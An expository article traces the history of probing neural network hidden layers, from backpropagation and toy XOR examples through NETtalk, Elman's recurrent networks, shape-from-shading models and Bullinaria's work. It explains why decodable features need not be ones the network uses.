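# Probing the hidden layers of neural networks before mechanistic interpretability, and what probing could not show

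## What a hidden layer is, and three questions to ask about it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness of each pixel in a photograph into a score for each thing the photograph might show. The numbers pass through one or more intermediate stages, called hidden layers. The designer chooses the number and size of the hidden layers, but not what they compute. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the network until its outputs are right often enough, and the hidden layers end up computing whatever helps produce those outputs.

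Since 1986 researchers have tried to find out what hidden layers represent. They have mostly recorded the layers' activity on many inputs and looked for patterns that go with something a person can name, such as an edge, a part of speech or the number of objects in a picture. Much of this work is older than the term "mechanistic interpretability", which means the attempt to recover the algorithm a network runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still counts the earlier studies as part of the field's history.

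### Units, weights and training

Layers consist of units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, describe max(0, z) as perhaps the most common function, where z is the sum. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In the simplest kind of network, every unit takes in all the activations of the previous layer, so units in the same layer differ only in their weights and biases.

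A single unit with two inputs divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. It can compute "both inputs are on" and "at least one is on", but not "exactly one is on", which is called exclusive or, or XOR. Minsky and Papert proved this in 1969. No line has the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. A hidden layer solves the problem by moving these points so that the last unit can separate them with a line.

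The trouble was how to find the weights. For an output unit the training examples supply the right answer, and one can nudge the weights towards it. For a hidden unit there is no right answer to compare with. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, gave a procedure that supplies a substitute. The network runs forwards on an example. Each output unit then gets an error signal: the correct output minus the actual one, times the slope of the unit's function at that point. Each hidden unit gets the error signals of the units it feeds, multiplied by the connecting weights and added up, again times its own slope. Every weight then changes by

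change in weight = η × (error signal of the receiving unit) × (activation of the sending unit),

where η, the learning rate, is a small constant. With η at 0.5, one of their networks solved XOR after 558 passes through the four possible inputs. They taught networks this problem hundreds of times, and training got stuck only twice. Nothing in the procedure favours hidden units that a person could describe. A weight changes because the change reduces the error, and for no other reason.

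### A layer's activity as a point in a space

Take a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Jurafsky and Martin use this pair of units, which they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, to show how a hidden layer lets a network compute XOR. The layer turns each input into two numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a plane. This plane is the layer's activation space, with one axis per unit. Layers in working networks have hundreds or thousands of axes, too many to draw, but the geometry is the same. In this example, the four inputs land on only three points: (0,0) goes to h = (0,0), (1,1) goes to h = (2,1), and both (0,1) and (1,0) go to h = (1,0).

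No single unit in this layer switches on only for the property "exactly one input is on", because h2 is high only when both inputs are on, while h1 is 1 for one input and 2 for both. The property can still be read from a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. The combination h1 − 2·h2 is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The property also corresponds to a region, which is a part of the space into which certain inputs fall. The neighbourhood of the point (1,0) contains the inputs with exactly one on, and no others. Regions are a more permissive criterion than directions, since enough oddly shaped regions can mark off any set of inputs, as long as the layer does not map an input in the set and one outside it to the same point.

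In the loose sense that the older work requires, a feature is a property of the input that correlates with some unit, direction or region of a layer. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the network does. That requirement is reasonable, but a researcher who has only found a pattern has yet to check whether it is met, and the small network shows how much that check can matter.

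### One hidden layer, three networks

The hidden layer feeds an output unit that computes a plain weighted sum of h1 and h2. We consider three different choices of the two weights.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 ("exactly one") | h1 − h2 ("at least one") | h2 ("both") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

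These three networks behave differently but have the same hidden layer. A linear probe is a separate classifier that learns to predict some property from a weighted sum of the activations, while the network itself stays fixed. If the property is "at least one input is on", the rule "h1 is greater than 0.5" is right on all four inputs. It must be right in all three networks, because the probe uses only the hidden-layer activations, which are the same in each. An observer therefore cannot tell from a perfect score which of the three networks was probed.

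An intervention can. This is a deliberate change to the activations during a run, made to see what happens to the output. The bluntest kind is ablation, which removes something altogether. Set h1 to zero on every input:

| Input | "Exactly one" network | "At least one" network | "Both" network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
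| (1,1) | 0 → −2 | 1 → −1 | 1 → 1 |

Ablating h1 in the third network does not affect how well it computes "both", even though it destroys the property "at least one". Without h1, the inputs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) all map to the same point, so a probe for "at least one" can get at most three of the four inputs right, the same score as answering yes every time. The property was decodable before the ablation, but the network did not use it. On the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues, "at least one" would be a feature of the first two networks but not the third, although all three hidden layers are identical.

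The table also shows a risk of ablation. Setting h1 to zero on the input (1,1) puts the layer at the point (0,1), which no real input produces. The resulting outputs, −2 and −1, don't correspond to an answer in any task a network was trained on.

The choice of what to change also matters. The combination h1 − h2 is another perfect probe for "at least one". Suppose somebody trusts its weights and, in the "both" network, pushes the layer from (1,0) one step against the probe, down in h1 and up in h2. The layer again arrives at (0,1). The probe's reading falls from 1 to −1, which indicates that no input is on, while the network's output rises from 0 to 1, which indicates that both are. The push shows that the output depends on h2, but not that it depends on the property the probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in a full-size language model, using activations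 recorded just before the model answers. Perturbing some of the components that a probe weighted heavily changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, so the probe's weights alone did not identify what the model used.

We can also probe the small network for the value of x1. This value is 0 at h = (0,0) and 1 at h = (2,1), but it can be either at h = (1,0), because the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) share that point. Any probe, however complex, must give one answer there, so it can be right on at most three of the four inputs. If all four are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The layer represents how many inputs are on, and knowing that number helps in guessing x1, which accounts for all of the extra 25 points. The score is therefore not evidence that the layer represents x1 a little unclearly.

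### Decodable, used, and by what algorithm

The example pulls apart three questions that are easy to run together.

- Is the property decodable? That is, can a probe predict it from the layer's activations, on inputs that the probe did not train on?
- Does the network use it? That is, does changing the property in the activations change the output accordingly?
- By what algorithm does the network compute the property and use it? That is, what sequence of steps do the weights carry out, from the input to the property and from there to the output?

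Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probes, course material from a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, makes the same distinction in two warnings to students. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, or that the model uses it the way the probe does.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses appears in trained networks as well as in toy ones with hand-picked weights. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image network to count black shapes on a grid, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. Such a network keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the image. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from a patch containing a shape. Yet copying such a patch's activations from a run on one image into a run on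 another with a different count, a technique known as activation patching, did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from these patches, but copying one from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. So a low probe score does not show that part of the network is unused. This is a single network on very simple pictures, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the pattern preliminary, but the result is enough to show that the two questions can have different answers.

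The question about the algorithm is harder, and it stays open even when we know the features and know that the network uses them. The network for "exactly one" can be described as counting or as doing logic. In the counting account, h1 is the number of inputs that are on, h2 is the excess over one, and the output is the number minus twice the excess. In the logical account, h1 above 0.5 means "at least one", h2 above 0.5 means "both", and the output is "at least one and not both". An intervention should distinguish the two. Suppose we change h1 from 2 to 1 on the input (1,1). This changes the count but leaves "at least one" true, so the counting account predicts a new output and the logical account predicts the old one. The output goes from 0 to −1, which matches the counting account's prediction.

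That result favors the counting account if the exact number matters. If anything above 0.5 means yes and everything else means no, 0 and −1 are the same answer, and the logical account passes this test and every other that swaps one of h1's values (0, 1 or 2) or h2's (0 or 1) for another. In the textbook version of the network, the output unit also turns negative sums into zero, so this intervention does not change the output. Both accounts name the right features and are true of the weights. Which of them is *the* algorithm depends on how finely one wants to explain the output.

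Networks with different weights can also solve the same task by different steps. Rumelhart and colleagues designed an XOR network by hand in which a single hidden unit turns on when both inputs are on and cancels the output. When they trained a network on XOR, its hidden unit turned on when neither input was on. They also trained networks to detect whether an odd number of four inputs were on. They wrote that the hidden units in the solutions generally count the inputs that are on, but the trained network they printed counts the inputs that are off.

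Sometimes the weights alone are enough to answer the algorithm question. The same chapter describes a network with two hidden units that decides whether a string of six zeros and ones reads the same in both directions. For each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so when a string is symmetric its weighted inputs cancel and both units stay off, which lets the output unit come on. On each side of the middle, the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, so every half-string gives a different sum and an asymmetric string never cancels. The two hidden units have weights of opposite sign, so any imbalance turns on at least one of them and shuts the output off. This solution was better than the one Rumelhart and colleagues had thought of.

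Such clean cases may be exceptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, then tested every possible sub-network. They found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. On average, the units in each of the 85 could be labelled as logic gates in 535.8 different ways consistent with their activations. There are so many explanations partly because the network has more units than XOR needs. When the researchers trained networks of the same size on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell but remained far above one. They grant that a person who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of several working explanations is true. But the result is awkward for anyone who wants to know what even such a small network does.

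Researchers took up these questions in roughly the order given here. For most of the period from 1986 to the late 2010s, they asked what they could find in a hidden layer, and they became very good at finding things. Later they systematically tested whether the network used what they had found, and after that they studied the network's algorithm.

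## 1986 to 1990: sorting the hidden activations of the first trained networks

In the smallest trained networks, a researcher could often tell what a hidden unit did by looking at its weights. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew up two family trees with the same shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. Together they contain 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are. The network received a person and a relationship and had to turn on the output unit for each correct relative. Every person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English or in the youngest generation.

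The 24 input units for people fed six hidden units through 144 weights, few enough to draw on a page. Each weight starts from an input unit that stands for a named person. The weights into one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another unit's weights followed generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another's followed the branch of the family. None of the six encoded a person's sex. Hinton's explanation is that words like "aunt" and "nephew" already fix the sex of the answer, and one of the hidden units that received the relationship encoded only that.

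Most of the six units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced very similar activations, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other. Hinton held back four of the 104 facts as a test and trained the network twice from different random weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Four facts are not many, but simple association would have done badly on them, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the right answer in training. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the same network as evidence that training can produce features that are not explicit in either the input or the output.

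To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. He ran this version for 1,500 passes through the examples, whereas without the shrinking 573 passes were enough to reach negligible error. He also suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active, instead of claiming that its activity means "this person is old". Each unit can then be regarded as a way of dividing everybody into two groups.

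### Why reading the weights stopped working

NETtalk was a much larger network that turned English spelling into phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987), the network took in a window of seven letters and produced the phoneme for the middle one. The surrounding letters provided context, because the same letter can stand for different sounds, like the "c" in "icy" and "cat". Each position in the window had 29 input units, one for each letter and a few for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden units, and the network had 18,629 weights.

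The network had too many weights to interpret by eye, and its hidden units were also hard to interpret. Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined the units' activations directly and found that about a fifth were highly active on a typical input. A few units had a clear role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. When the researchers trained more networks from different random starting weights, the networks performed about equally well but had completely different weights. No unit in one network could be matched to a unit with the same function in another, so a description of a single unit would have applied only to the network it came from.

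### From activations to a tree

Researchers could also compare whole patterns of activity instead of examining single units. Rosenberg (1987) did this most thoroughly, in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, using a modified version of NETtalk. Most of the original network's output units represented features of how the mouth makes a sound, such as voicing or tongue height. Rosenberg instead gave each phoneme its own output unit. Had he kept the original outputs, finding tongue height in the hidden layer would have been no surprise, since training would have put it there.

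His procedure, which others used with small variations, goes as follows.

1. Train the network, then switch learning off.
2. Run it on new inputs and record every hidden unit's activation. Rosenberg trained on about 16,000 words from a pocket dictionary and recorded on 1,000 others, where the network got 90 per cent of the phonemes right.
3. Group the recordings by some category and average within each group. Rosenberg grouped them by correct phoneme and left out the cases where the network had guessed wrong. This gave him 48 phonemes, each with a list of 80 average activations.
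4. Compute how similar each pair of averages is.
5. Feed the similarities to a method that looks for structure in them.

For step 4 Rosenberg used the correlation coefficient. Write m(p,i) for the average activation of hidden unit i on phoneme p, and m̄(p) for the mean of that phoneme's 80 values. Then for phonemes p and q

r(p,q) = Σᵢ [m(p,i) − m̄(p)] · [m(q,i) − m̄(q)] / √( Σᵢ [m(p,i) − m̄(p)]² · Σᵢ [m(q,i) − m̄(q)]² ).

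The dissimilarity of the two phonemes is d(p,q) = 1 − r(p,q), which is 0 when the two patterns are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are uncorrelated.

Hierarchical clustering turns these dissimilarities into a tree. At the start, every phoneme is a cluster of its own. The method finds the two closest clusters, merges them, and repeats until only one is left. It therefore needs a rule for the distance between clusters with several members, and Rosenberg used the average over all pairs:

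D(A,B) = (1 / |A||B|) · Σ d(a,b), summed over every a in A and every b in B.

Suppose the distance between the first and second of three phonemes is 0.2, between the first and third 0.6, and between the second and third 0.8. The first two merge at height 0.2. The third joins them at 0.7, the average of 0.6 and 0.8. Other rules use the largest distance (0.8 here) or the smallest (0.6), and can produce different trees from the same data.

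Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any set of numbers, even random activations, but the branches of a random tree would not correspond to categories anyone could name. A tree is evidence only if its branches match categories that were not used to build it.

Principal components are a way of finding directions in activation space. Take a set of n activation vectors x₁ … xₙ and subtract their mean from each. The first principal component is the direction w, of length 1, along which the points are most spread out, which means that it maximises

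(1/n) · Σₖ (w · xₖ)².

Each later direction maximises the variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ, so they satisfy Cw = λw. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along w, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that direction's share of the total variance.

Principal components are often hard to interpret, so Rosenberg used a form of factor analysis that rotates them to make interpretation easier. He treated the phonemes as the variables, so each factor is a pattern over the 80 hidden units. A phoneme's loading on a factor is the correlation between the phoneme's average pattern and the factor's pattern.

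### What Rosenberg found in NETtalk

The tree split first into a branch that held only vowels and a branch where all but two phonemes were consonants. The vowels then divided by whether a speaker makes them with the tongue towards the front of the mouth, as in "bet", or further back, as in "book", and then by the height of the tongue. The consonants mostly grouped by letter instead. One group held the sounds at the start of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test", all of which the letter "t" typically stands for.

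To check the pattern among the vowels, Rosenberg ran a factor analysis on the ten that keep one tongue position throughout. Three factors accounted for 68 per cent of the variance, and he read them as lowness, backness and frontness. The fit was not perfect, since the weak vowel in the second syllable of "women" also loaded highly on frontness. He then used linear regression to predict textbook values for the tongue's position and height in each vowel from that vowel's three loadings. The predictions correlated with the textbook values at r = 0.96 for both position and height.

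Rosenberg's regression closely resembles a linear probe, a method researchers formalized only decades later. Each loading measures how closely a vowel's activations follow a certain pattern across the units, and the regression takes a weighted sum of three loadings. But Rosenberg fitted it to ten averages rather than to individual inputs, and he held back no vowel to test the fit, so he had not shown that tongue position could be decoded.

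Chance is a poor explanation for the correlation of 0.96, even with only ten vowels and three predictors. If the textbook values had been random numbers, three predictors and a constant would still have accounted for a third of their variation on average, which corresponds to an r of about 0.58. The real fit accounts for 92 per cent. Reducing the data to three factors was also essential, because a regression on the 80 raw activations could have matched almost any ten numbers perfectly, including made-up vowel heights.

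### The network's errors, and the spelling of English

Rosenberg also analysed the network's outputs, reasoning that if it represented two vowels in similar ways, it should sometimes mistake one for the other. He tabulated its outputs for each phoneme on the same 1,000 words and analysed the table as he had analysed the activations. The network rarely confused vowels with consonants, and its confusions among vowels fell roughly into front, back and "not high" groups. Regressions on four factors from this table predicted tongue position with r = 0.87 and height with r = 0.85.

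These figures are weaker than they look. Four predictors fitted to ten random values would give an r of about 0.67, and both results narrowly missed statistical significance. The network also made so few errors that there was little to analyse. Even a strong result would not have shown which aspect of the hidden activations the output units depend on, because similar activations tend to produce similar outputs whichever aspect it is. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did intervene on NETtalk by adding random amounts to all its weights, and performance declined only gradually as the amounts grew. This showed that the network was robust, but it could not show whether the network used tongue position, because the damage was not aimed at any feature.

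Rosenberg's most revealing check addressed why the analysis had arranged vowels by tongue position when the network had never received a sound. Using the dictionary, he counted how often each of the ten vowels is spelled with each letter. The vowel in "bat" is spelled with an "a" 99.9 per cent of the time, and the vowel in "book" is split evenly between "o" and "u". He then ran the same analysis on these percentages, without using the network.

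| What Rosenberg analysed | Factors | r for tongue position | r for vowel height | Typical r if the textbook values were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| The network's errors | 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Spelling percentages | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Spelling alone predicts tongue position practically as well as the hidden layer does. English vowels that are pronounced close together in the mouth tend to share letters, so a network that encodes letters will also roughly encode tongue position. The hidden layer does contain this information, but the network could get it from the spellings in the dictionary without learning anything about speech.

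Spelling percentages predict vowel height with a correlation of only 0.79, not much above the 0.67 that random values would give, while the hidden layer reaches 0.96. Rosenberg suggested that height depends on several letters at once, which the network could use but his table of single letters could not capture. If so, a network with a window of only one letter should have trouble learning height. He did not report testing this, and a difference between two correlations over ten vowels is weak evidence by itself.

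The finer branches also differed between the two studies. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had clustered the original NETtalk's hidden activations for 79 letter-sound pairings. They too found a clean split between vowels and consonants, but below it the vowels grouped by letter and the consonants mostly by sound, nearly the reverse of Rosenberg's result. The vowel results may conflict less than they seem to, because grouping English vowels by letter gives much the same groups as grouping them by tongue position. For the consonants, a plausible cause is the original network's output code, which represented how each sound is made. The studies also used different training words, distance measures and merging rules, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

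### Sonar echoes

In 1988 Gorman and Sejnowski applied the same style of analysis to sound. They trained networks to tell whether a sonar echo came from a metal cylinder or a similarly shaped rock on the sea floor. The input for each echo was 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band. They trained on half of their 208 echoes and tested on the other half, and the best networks classified about 90 per cent of the test echoes correctly. A method that copies the label of the most similar known echo got 82.7 per cent.

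Gorman and Sejnowski used the weights between the inputs and the hidden units to identify signal features that the units detected. They judged the network's strategy comparable to that of trained human listeners. Three such listeners scored between 88 and 97 per cent on 100 echoes each, which is comparable to the network's accuracy. The strategies are harder to compare, because the listeners may have used information in the raw sound that was missing from the network's 60 input numbers.

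### Nouns and verbs from word order

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) describes a network trained to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. Its hidden layer of 150 units received the current word and a copy of its own activations from the previous step, which gave it a memory of earlier words. Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary had its own input unit, so the input for "boy" was no more like the input for "girl" than the one for "smash". Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates such as "human, verb of eating, food", and joined them without breaks.

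After six training passes through the text, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through the network once more and averaged the hidden activations for each word. A cluster tree of these averages separated nouns from verbs. It divided verbs by whether they take a direct object, and nouns into animate and inanimate, with further groups for humans, large animals, small animals, breakable things and food. Elman had not given the network these categories, but his program had used them to build the sentences, so the network had recovered a known structure from word order.

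In a footnote, Elman reports a warning from Tony Plate, a fellow researcher, that hidden activations in such a network depend heavily on the preceding words. Nouns of one kind tend to follow the same words, so their average activations will be similar, possibly even in a network that has learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all the roughly 27,000 individual activation patterns. Every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch, and above that level the tree was the same as before. Within the branches, "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly clustered apart from "boy" at the end, and "girl" showed the same division.

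That check addressed only part of Plate's concern. The current word feeds directly into the hidden layer, so different occurrences of a word would probably lie close together even before training. Clustering the untrained network's hidden activations would have been a more direct test. In another demonstration, Elman replaced "man" with a made-up word, "zog", throughout a new set of sentences. Without any further training, "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. Its input unit had never been active in training, so the weights from that unit had never changed, and the word's position must have come from the words around it. Elman took this as a sign that context can supply part of a word's meaning, but the result is also close to the effect that Plate described.

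Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's study and found that the tree depended on how they averaged the hidden activations. Averaging by the current word, as Elman had done, separated nouns from verbs poorly in their network, which also predicted less accurately than his. Averaging by the word to be predicted worked much better. They then repeated the analysis without a network, as Rosenberg had done with spelling. They clustered words by the probabilities of the words that follow them and obtained a tree very similar to the one from hidden activations averaged by current word.

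### What the researchers concluded

Although the similarity between the data and the hidden layer disappointed some researchers, Chater and Conkey took it to mean that the network was sampling the right statistics. They recommended studying the statistics of real language directly to find out what such networks could be expected to learn. Rosenberg found a link in English between where a speaker makes a vowel and how the vowel is spelled. As far as he knew, nobody had described this link before, and he looked for it only because of what he had seen in the hidden layer.

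Sejnowski and Rosenberg clustered the hidden activations of three networks with entirely different weights, and the resulting trees agreed in all but details. They inferred that the stable properties of a network lie in groups of units, and that a detailed map of the connections between neurons in the cortex might not reveal much about function. The three networks were trained on the same words, so they would be expected to share whatever structure those words contain, but wherever the structure came from, entirely different weights had produced nearly the same clusters.

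Some work came closer to addressing how a network does its task. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network on strings of symbols from a finite-state grammar. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly. Clustering showed that its hidden activations encoded the path taken through the grammar so far, as far as that path mattered for predicting the next symbol. The researchers knew a correct procedure in advance, so they could compare the clusters with its states.

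No such procedure was available for most tasks. Elman called his results preliminary and pointed out that a cluster tree shows individual states but not the order in which the network moves through them. He was starting to plot those movements using principal components. Rosenberg thought NETtalk might solve parts of the pronunciation problem in elegant and perhaps novel ways. But his trees and factors showed only which phonemes produced similar activations, and he expected that learning more would require better-suited tools.

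## 1987 to the 1990s: first evidence that such descriptions mislead

Terrence Sejnowski, who had built NETtalk with Rosenberg, also helped produce an early case in which an accurate description of hidden units suggested the wrong function. In 1962 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond better to bars and edges at a particular angle than to spots of light. Most researchers assumed that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) questioned this assumption in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*. Boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The same cells also respond, more weakly, to gradual shading, and these weaker responses might be useful too.

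### Edge detectors in a network that computes curvature

Sejnowski and Lehky trained a network on 2,000 generated images of smoothly curved matte surfaces without edges. At any point, a surface has two principal curvatures, which are the largest and smallest curvatures of the lines through that point. On a cylinder, for example, the largest curvature runs around the cylinder, and the smallest, which is zero, runs along its length. The network had to output both curvatures and the direction of the larger one. The lighting direction varied, but the light always came from above, because a bump lit from one side can look the same as a dent lit from the other.

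The 122 input units formed two overlapping grids of 61. Each unit compared the brightness of a small spot with the brightness around it, as cells in the retina do. One grid responded to bright spots and the other to dark ones. These units fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units in four rows of six. The columns stood for directions, and each principal curvature had two rows, one for convex surfaces and one for concave. After about 40,000 image presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also did well on new images.

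A unit's receptive field is the pattern of input that drives it. In this network, one can read it from the incoming weights. Most of the hidden units had striped receptive fields, with excitatory and inhibitory bands at a particular angle. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) called them "surprisingly similar" to those of real neurons in the visual cortex. Anyone who knew only these receptive fields would have taken the units for edge detectors, but the network's training images contained no edges.

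The outgoing weights led to a different description of the hidden units. Sejnowski and Lehky called the pattern of a unit's effects on later units its projective field, and they used it to sort the hidden units into three types. Some had outgoing weights that varied between the six columns but hardly between the rows, so they supplied information about the direction of the larger curvature. Others distinguished convex from concave, largely regardless of direction. A few units, with round receptive fields, distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller. The same three types appeared in many training runs from different random weights, whereas no hidden unit in one NETtalk network had a counterpart in another.

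The output units provide the clearest evidence because the designers had assigned their function. Sejnowski and Lehky tested these units as a physiologist would, with bars of light that varied in position, angle, width and length. Every output unit preferred bars at a certain angle and responded less when the bar was too long, as some neurons in the visual cortex do. A physiologist who recorded from the output units would have had good evidence for the wrong conclusion that their function was to detect bars.

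A receptive field describes how an input becomes an activation, but not how that activation affects later units. In an extreme example, the three toy networks for "exactly one", "at least one" and "both" have hidden units with identical receptive fields and differ only in their projective fields.

These results prove that the evidence for edge detection was compatible with another function, but not that neurons in the cortex compute curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky proposed testing real neurons with curved surfaces. They also saw limits to the projective field. Some of the hidden units had irregular receptive fields, and combinations of units might carry information that can't be seen in any single unit. They worked out what each unit contributed by looking at weights. The only results they reported from interventions were that about 20 hidden units were enough for full performance and that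 removing the unused ones changed nothing.

### Exception words in the wrong cluster

*Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) compared cluster trees with what a network actually did and found that the trees had a similar limitation. Bullinaria gave a fuller account in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, a chapter of *Neural Network Analysis, Architectures and Applications* (Browne, 1997).

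Bullinaria's network was a descendant of NETtalk with a window of 13 letters and 300 hidden units. He trained it on 2,998 one-syllable words until it pronounced every one correctly, including irregular words. It also pronounced 98.8 per cent of 166 made-up words acceptably. About 30 hidden units would have been enough for the training words, but he used ten times as many because he wanted to model the effects of brain damage and needed a network that would still work after losing a single unit.

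The tree for average activations looked much as it had for NETtalk, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate branches. He then clustered 72 words containing the letter "i". The resulting tree seemed to separate words with the long sound, as in "file", from words with the short one, as in "pick". But it put "pint" in the short group with "tint", and "give" in the long group with "gibe". It also put a whole family of regular exceptions, including "bind", "find" and "mind", in the wrong branch. The network pronounced all of these words correctly. The tree reflected the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, but not the exceptions, which the network had also learned.

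Averages could mislead too. For words with the letter "o", the average points for different pronunciations lay closer to one another than to the words they were meant to represent. This is a problem for analyses like Rosenberg's, which started from averages and did not examine individual words.

Bullinaria's explanation is that clustering compares words by the distance between their hidden-unit activations, while an output unit computes a weighted sum of those activations, with much larger weights on some hidden units than on others. Suppose words A and B differ in only one hidden unit, by 0.3, and that unit's weight to the output unit is 20. Words A and C differ by 1 in each of four hidden units, whose weights to the output unit are all zero. Clustering groups A with B, because the distance from A to B is 0.3 and the distance from A to C is 2. But the output unit receives the same sum for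 A and C, and its sum for B differs by 6.

The distances also had less structure than the tree suggested. Among the 72 words, the average distance between two points was 3.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.8, so most pairs were about equally far apart.

The first two principal components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but many exceptions still fell in the wrong group. In the full training data, the first three components accounted for only 9.6, 7.8 and 6.7 per cent of the variance, so a plot of any two leaves out most of the variation in the layer's activity. Principal components, like distances, also ignore the output weights.

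### A perfect score on random groups

In the next method, discriminant analysis, the researcher chooses labeled groups and finds the direction in activation space that best separates them. It is a kind of linear probe in today's terms. Bullinaria applied it to words with long and short "i".

A direction v gives each word k the score sₖ = v · xₖ, where xₖ is the word's list of hidden activations. Write s̄ for the average score of all the words, and s̄(g) for the average score of the n(g) words in group g. The method chooses v to maximise

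B/S = Σ n(g) · [s̄(g) − s̄]², summed over the groups / Σ [sₖ − s̄]², summed over the words.

The denominator S measures how much the scores vary overall, and B is the part of that variation between the groups. The ratio B/S is 1 if all the words in each group have the same score and the two groups differ. It is 0 if the groups have the same average. For example, if the scores are 1 and 1 in one group and 3 and 3 in the other, B/S is 1. If they are 0 and 2 in the first group and 2 and 4 in the second, the group averages stay the same, but B/S falls to 0.5.

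With 160 words, the long and short sounds separated perfectly (B/S = 1.0000). When Bullinaria assigned the words to two groups at random and repeated the analysis, the ratio was again 1.0000. This check resembles the control tasks that researchers introduced for probes some 25 years later.

The direction v has 300 adjustable numbers and only 160 labels to match. Unless some of the activation patterns are redundant, some choice of v fits any set of labels exactly, so the perfect score is not evidence of how the network represents vowels. A regression of ten vowel heights on NETtalk's 80 raw activations would have had the same problem.

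He next used all 511 relevant words in the training data, 239 with the long sound and 272 with the short. The real groups scored 0.98 and the random groups 0.61. A score of 0.61 is about what one should expect from meaningless labels, though it might look respectable without the comparison. For two groups, the best possible B/S equals the share of the variation in the labels that a linear regression on the activations explains. With 300 predictors and 511 random labels, that share averages 300/510, or 0.59. The same arithmetic gives the chance figures for Rosenberg's regressions on ten vowels.

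The result of 0.98 was well above chance, so the layer did contain information about the vowel. But the direction was a poor guide to how the network worked, because it failed to classify new and made-up words properly, even when the network pronounced them correctly.

Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and made-up words by combining beginnings, vowels and endings. With that many, random labels should give a B/S of only about 0.02, so chance was unlikely to explain the real groups' B/S of 0.83. But the groups overlapped, with 2,454 of the long-vowel words and 3,828 of the short-vowel words scoring in the range where both groups occurred.

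This time the problem was the quantity that discriminant analysis maximises, which is higher for directions along which each group is compact. Training the network does not favour such directions, because an S-shaped function squeezes each output into the range between 0 and 1. Once the sum going into that function is large, doubling it hardly changes the output, so training does not reduce the scatter of the words on each side of the boundary.

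Bullinaria therefore adjusted the direction step by step until all 14,766 words were on the correct side, which lowered B/S to 0.73. If the new direction had matched the one the network used, words near its boundary should also have had borderline network outputs, but the correlation was very poor. The probe had perfect accuracy, yet it had found something other than what determined the network's answers.

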